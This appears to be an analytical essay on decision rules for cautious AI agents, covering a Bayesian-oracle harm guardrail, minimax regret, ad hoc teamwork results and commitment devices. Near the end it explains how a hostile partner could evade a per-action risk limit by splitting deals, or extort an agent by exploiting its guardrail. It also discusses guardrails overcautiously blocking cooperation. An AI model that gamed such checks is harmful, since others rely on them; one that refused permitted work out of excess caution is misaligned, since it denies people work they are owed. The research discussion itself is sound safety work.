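*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a guardrail that estimates the highest chance of harm that any plausible theory gives an action, and forbids the action if that chance exceeds a limit C. The agent chooses among the remaining actions as it normally would.

To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by weight. A theory counts if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it, so a smaller α lets in more theories. Suppose the agent has three theories about its neighbour:

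| What the neighbour does | Weight | Payoff from splitting the load | Chance of poisoning the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its share | 0.60 | 10 | 0 |
| Defaults | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends contaminated water through the shared pipe | 0.01 | 0 | 50% |

Let C be 1%. At α = 0.05, only the first two theories count. Neither predicts poisoning, so the agent compares an expected payoff of 6 with the 4 from working alone, and splits the load. An agent following the maximin rule over the same two theories would have refused because of the second. At α = 0.005, the third theory counts as well, and its 50% is far over the limit, so the guardrail forbids the deal. (A guardrail that averaged over the theories would put the risk at 0.5% and allow it.)

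Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is below δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the chance of harm. If that starting weight is 0.1 and the designers want 95% assurance (δ = 0.05), α must be below 0.005, and the agent has to refuse this deal.

The test of the guardrail used a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high, over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. Limiting pessimism to a single kind of harm didn't prevent overcaution in the test, though the machine was an unusually hard case because the most rewarding arms were also the most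 likely to cause an explosion.

Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk over a lifetime of actions. If every pull has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 pulls have about a 93% chance of causing at least one. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 actions, C would have to be about one in 100,000, and few theories about a stranger could meet that limit.

Bengio and colleagues leave collecting data about harm to future work. They also list overcaution as an open problem, because a simple theory that fits all the data may still class a harmless action as harmful. They suggest a mentor's demonstrations as a remedy. This brings back the difficulty with first deals, but the mentor now has to demonstrate only deals that could cause the specified harm.

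### Minimising regret

Another approach changes what counts as a bad result. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, apply to games a rule that Leonard Savage and Jürg Niehans proposed around 1950:

regret = best payoff available against what the partner does − payoff received

Minimax regret selects the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest. It counts a missed opportunity as a loss, which maximin doesn't.

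Halpern and Pass use the traveler's dilemma to show the difference between maximising the guaranteed payoff and minimising regret. Two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical damaged luggage. If the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, with $2 added for the traveller who claimed less and $2 deducted from the other. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2, which is also the only claim that guarantees a positive payoff. Minimising regret twice, the second time considering only the claims left after the first, leads to $97. When 51 game theorists submitted strategies for this game, $97 had the highest average payoff against all the entries, $85.09, while $2 averaged $3.92.

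In the stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag with probability x has a regret of 1 − x if its partner hunts stag and 3x if its partner hunts hare. Its worst-case regret is lowest when these are equal, at x = 1/4. An agent that minimizes worst-case regret therefore hunts stag a quarter of the time, and its regret is at most 0.75. But two such agents both hunt stag only one time in sixteen, and they average 2.5 each, less than the 3 they would get by always hunting hare.

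The rule favours cooperation more in the water plant example, because splitting the load gains 6 if it works and loses 4 if it doesn't. The agent splits the load 60% of the time. If it can't randomise, it always splits the load, because its largest possible regret is 4 if it splits and 6 if it works alone.

Minimax regret doesn't rule out disasters, however. If a bad neighbour could cause a loss of 1,004 compared with working alone, the agent would still rely on the neighbour 6 times in 1,010. Over 52 Tuesdays, it has about a 27% chance of doing so at least once. The rule suits losses the agent can recover from, but it would need a separate limit on catastrophic ones.

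Which rule works better with real partners depends on who they are. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained agents to do well with the worst mix of partners from a fixed group. Some agents maximised their lowest score, and others minimised their largest regret. The agents played a three-round prisoner's dilemma with partners from their training group, and the cooking game *Overcooked* with partners from a standard benchmark.

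| | Maximin agent | Minimax-regret agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: lowest score | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: largest regret | 9.00 | 3.79 |
| Cooking: lowest score | 224.9 | 148.7 |
| Cooking: largest regret | 118.0 | 187.1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin agent trained mostly against a partner who always defected, so it learned to defect and never learned how to respond to a partner who cooperated. In the kitchen, it did better on every measure, including regret. One likely reason is that every partner had been trained to cook and none were saboteurs, so preparing for the worst one meant learning to work with a clumsy or selfish partner. Villin and colleagues also had to estimate the best possible score with each partner, which makes regret harder to minimise.

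The result suggests that the choice of possible partners can matter more than the choice of rule. *ROTATE* (2025) makes that choice explicit by minimising the worst regret over competent teammates only, so its guarantee does not cover incompetent or hostile ones.

### Ruling out bad behaviour

A designer who leaves hostile partners out of the ambiguity set assumes that the partner won't be hostile, but sometimes the partner can make that assumption safe. Suppose the neighbouring plant pays a deposit of 5 to a third party, who gives it to the agent if the neighbour defaults. Splitting the load now yields the agent at least 5, so even an agent that follows the maximin rule accepts. Strategically robust equilibrium narrows the set by limiting how far a partner may stray from its expected play, whereas a deposit removes the agent's loss without restricting what the partner can do.

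Software agents may have further options. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code, an idea due to Tennenholtz. In the stag hunt, a program could hunt stag if the other program is identical to itself and hunt hare otherwise. It gets 4 against a copy of itself and 3 against any other program, so being willing to cooperate does not lower its guaranteed payoff of 3. The test is brittle, because a single extra comment in the other program's code makes both hunt hare.

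The code must also actually control the partner. In Clifton's example, two robots each press a button, and nothing proves that the button pressed matches the program's output. If the agent knows only that the probability of a mismatch is at most q, hunting stag with a copy guarantees an expected payoff of 4(1 − q), which is better than hare if q is below 25%. If the possible harm were a poisoned town, the tolerable q would be far smaller.

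Commitments can also do harm. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first, and they crash if both do. A partner that can bind itself to a fair deal may be just as able to bind itself to a threat. A pessimist is helped by the power to make specific kinds of promises, such as those backed by a deposit against default. Clifton asks what society would look like if people could commit to anything. The law generally doesn't let people arrange to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat.

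### The argument against separation

A critic could accept all these methods and still doubt that caution about disasters can leave cooperation alone. The argument has three premises:

1. Some irreversible harms happen through a partner's choices.
2. A hostile partner can behave exactly like a friendly one until it does the harm.
3. If others know what an agent trusts, they can exploit it.

The critic concludes that an agent cautious enough to prevent irreversible harm must also be cautious about partners.

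The premise about partners' choices is true of only some deals. A neighbour that just treats its own share of the water can do nothing worse to the agent than default, but if the two plants share a pipe, it can poison the agent's customers. A valve that lets water flow only towards the neighbour would remove that danger whatever the neighbour wants, and the agent could then treat the deal like any other. A designer who can identify channels like the pipe can therefore make the agent cautious about them without making it wary of every stranger.

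Refusing a partner can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose an agent runs a water plant during a heatwave, and working alone might have a 2% chance of leaving a hospital without water. A guardrail with a 1% limit would forbid both working alone and a deal it considers riskier still. In Bengio and colleagues' test, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action, but a water plant can't stop. The agent would need a mentor or a rule for choosing the less dangerous option.

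A harmful neighbour can also imitate a friendly one, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the agent thinks its neighbour is 99 times as likely to be friendly as to be waiting for a chance to do harm. If both kinds would behave identically until that chance comes, the odds are still 99 to 1 after 1,000 good deals. The rival model in Cohen and Hutter's proof survives for the same reason. Asking for help only in unfamiliar situations doesn't solve this either, since Plaut and colleagues assume situations that look alike are about equally safe, which isn't true here.

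A good record does make less patient enemies unlikely. After 100 peaceful days, a neighbour with a 5% chance of striking each day becomes about 170 times less likely relative to a friendly one. The patient enemy must also provide real help while it waits. If the agent can recover from the eventual betrayal, that help can offset the harm, as it does for an agent that keeps a running balance. Help can't offset irreversible harm, so the agent has to limit what the neighbour can do or find out what it intends. Inspecting a software partner's internal workings might reveal its intentions, but, as Smith and colleagues argue, nobody can tell how well a deception detector works without reliable examples of deception.

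The premise about exploitation is weaker than it looks, at least for ordinary losses, because a risk-neutral agent still tracks its partner's behaviour. The agent does better alone only if the neighbour defaults more than 60% of the time, so a neighbour that exploits the agent's trust can take the whole gain from cooperation but can't push the agent's average below 4 for long. The danger is greater near the catastrophe limit. A hostile partner that knows C could propose 100 deals, each with a risk just under 1%, for a combined chance of disaster of about 63%. A budget for the total risk, rather than a limit on each deal, would prevent this.

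Others can also exploit an agent's caution if they know about it. Suppose the neighbour threatens to dump waste in the river unless the agent pays. Dumping would hurt the neighbour and gain it nothing once the agent had refused, so in a single encounter an agent that considers the neighbour's incentives can ignore the threat. But if the guardrail allows for even one theory in which the neighbour carries out the threat, it may forbid the agent from refusing, and the agent will pay. Anyone who knows how the guardrail works can then demand money by making an unlikely disaster just plausible enough to trigger it.
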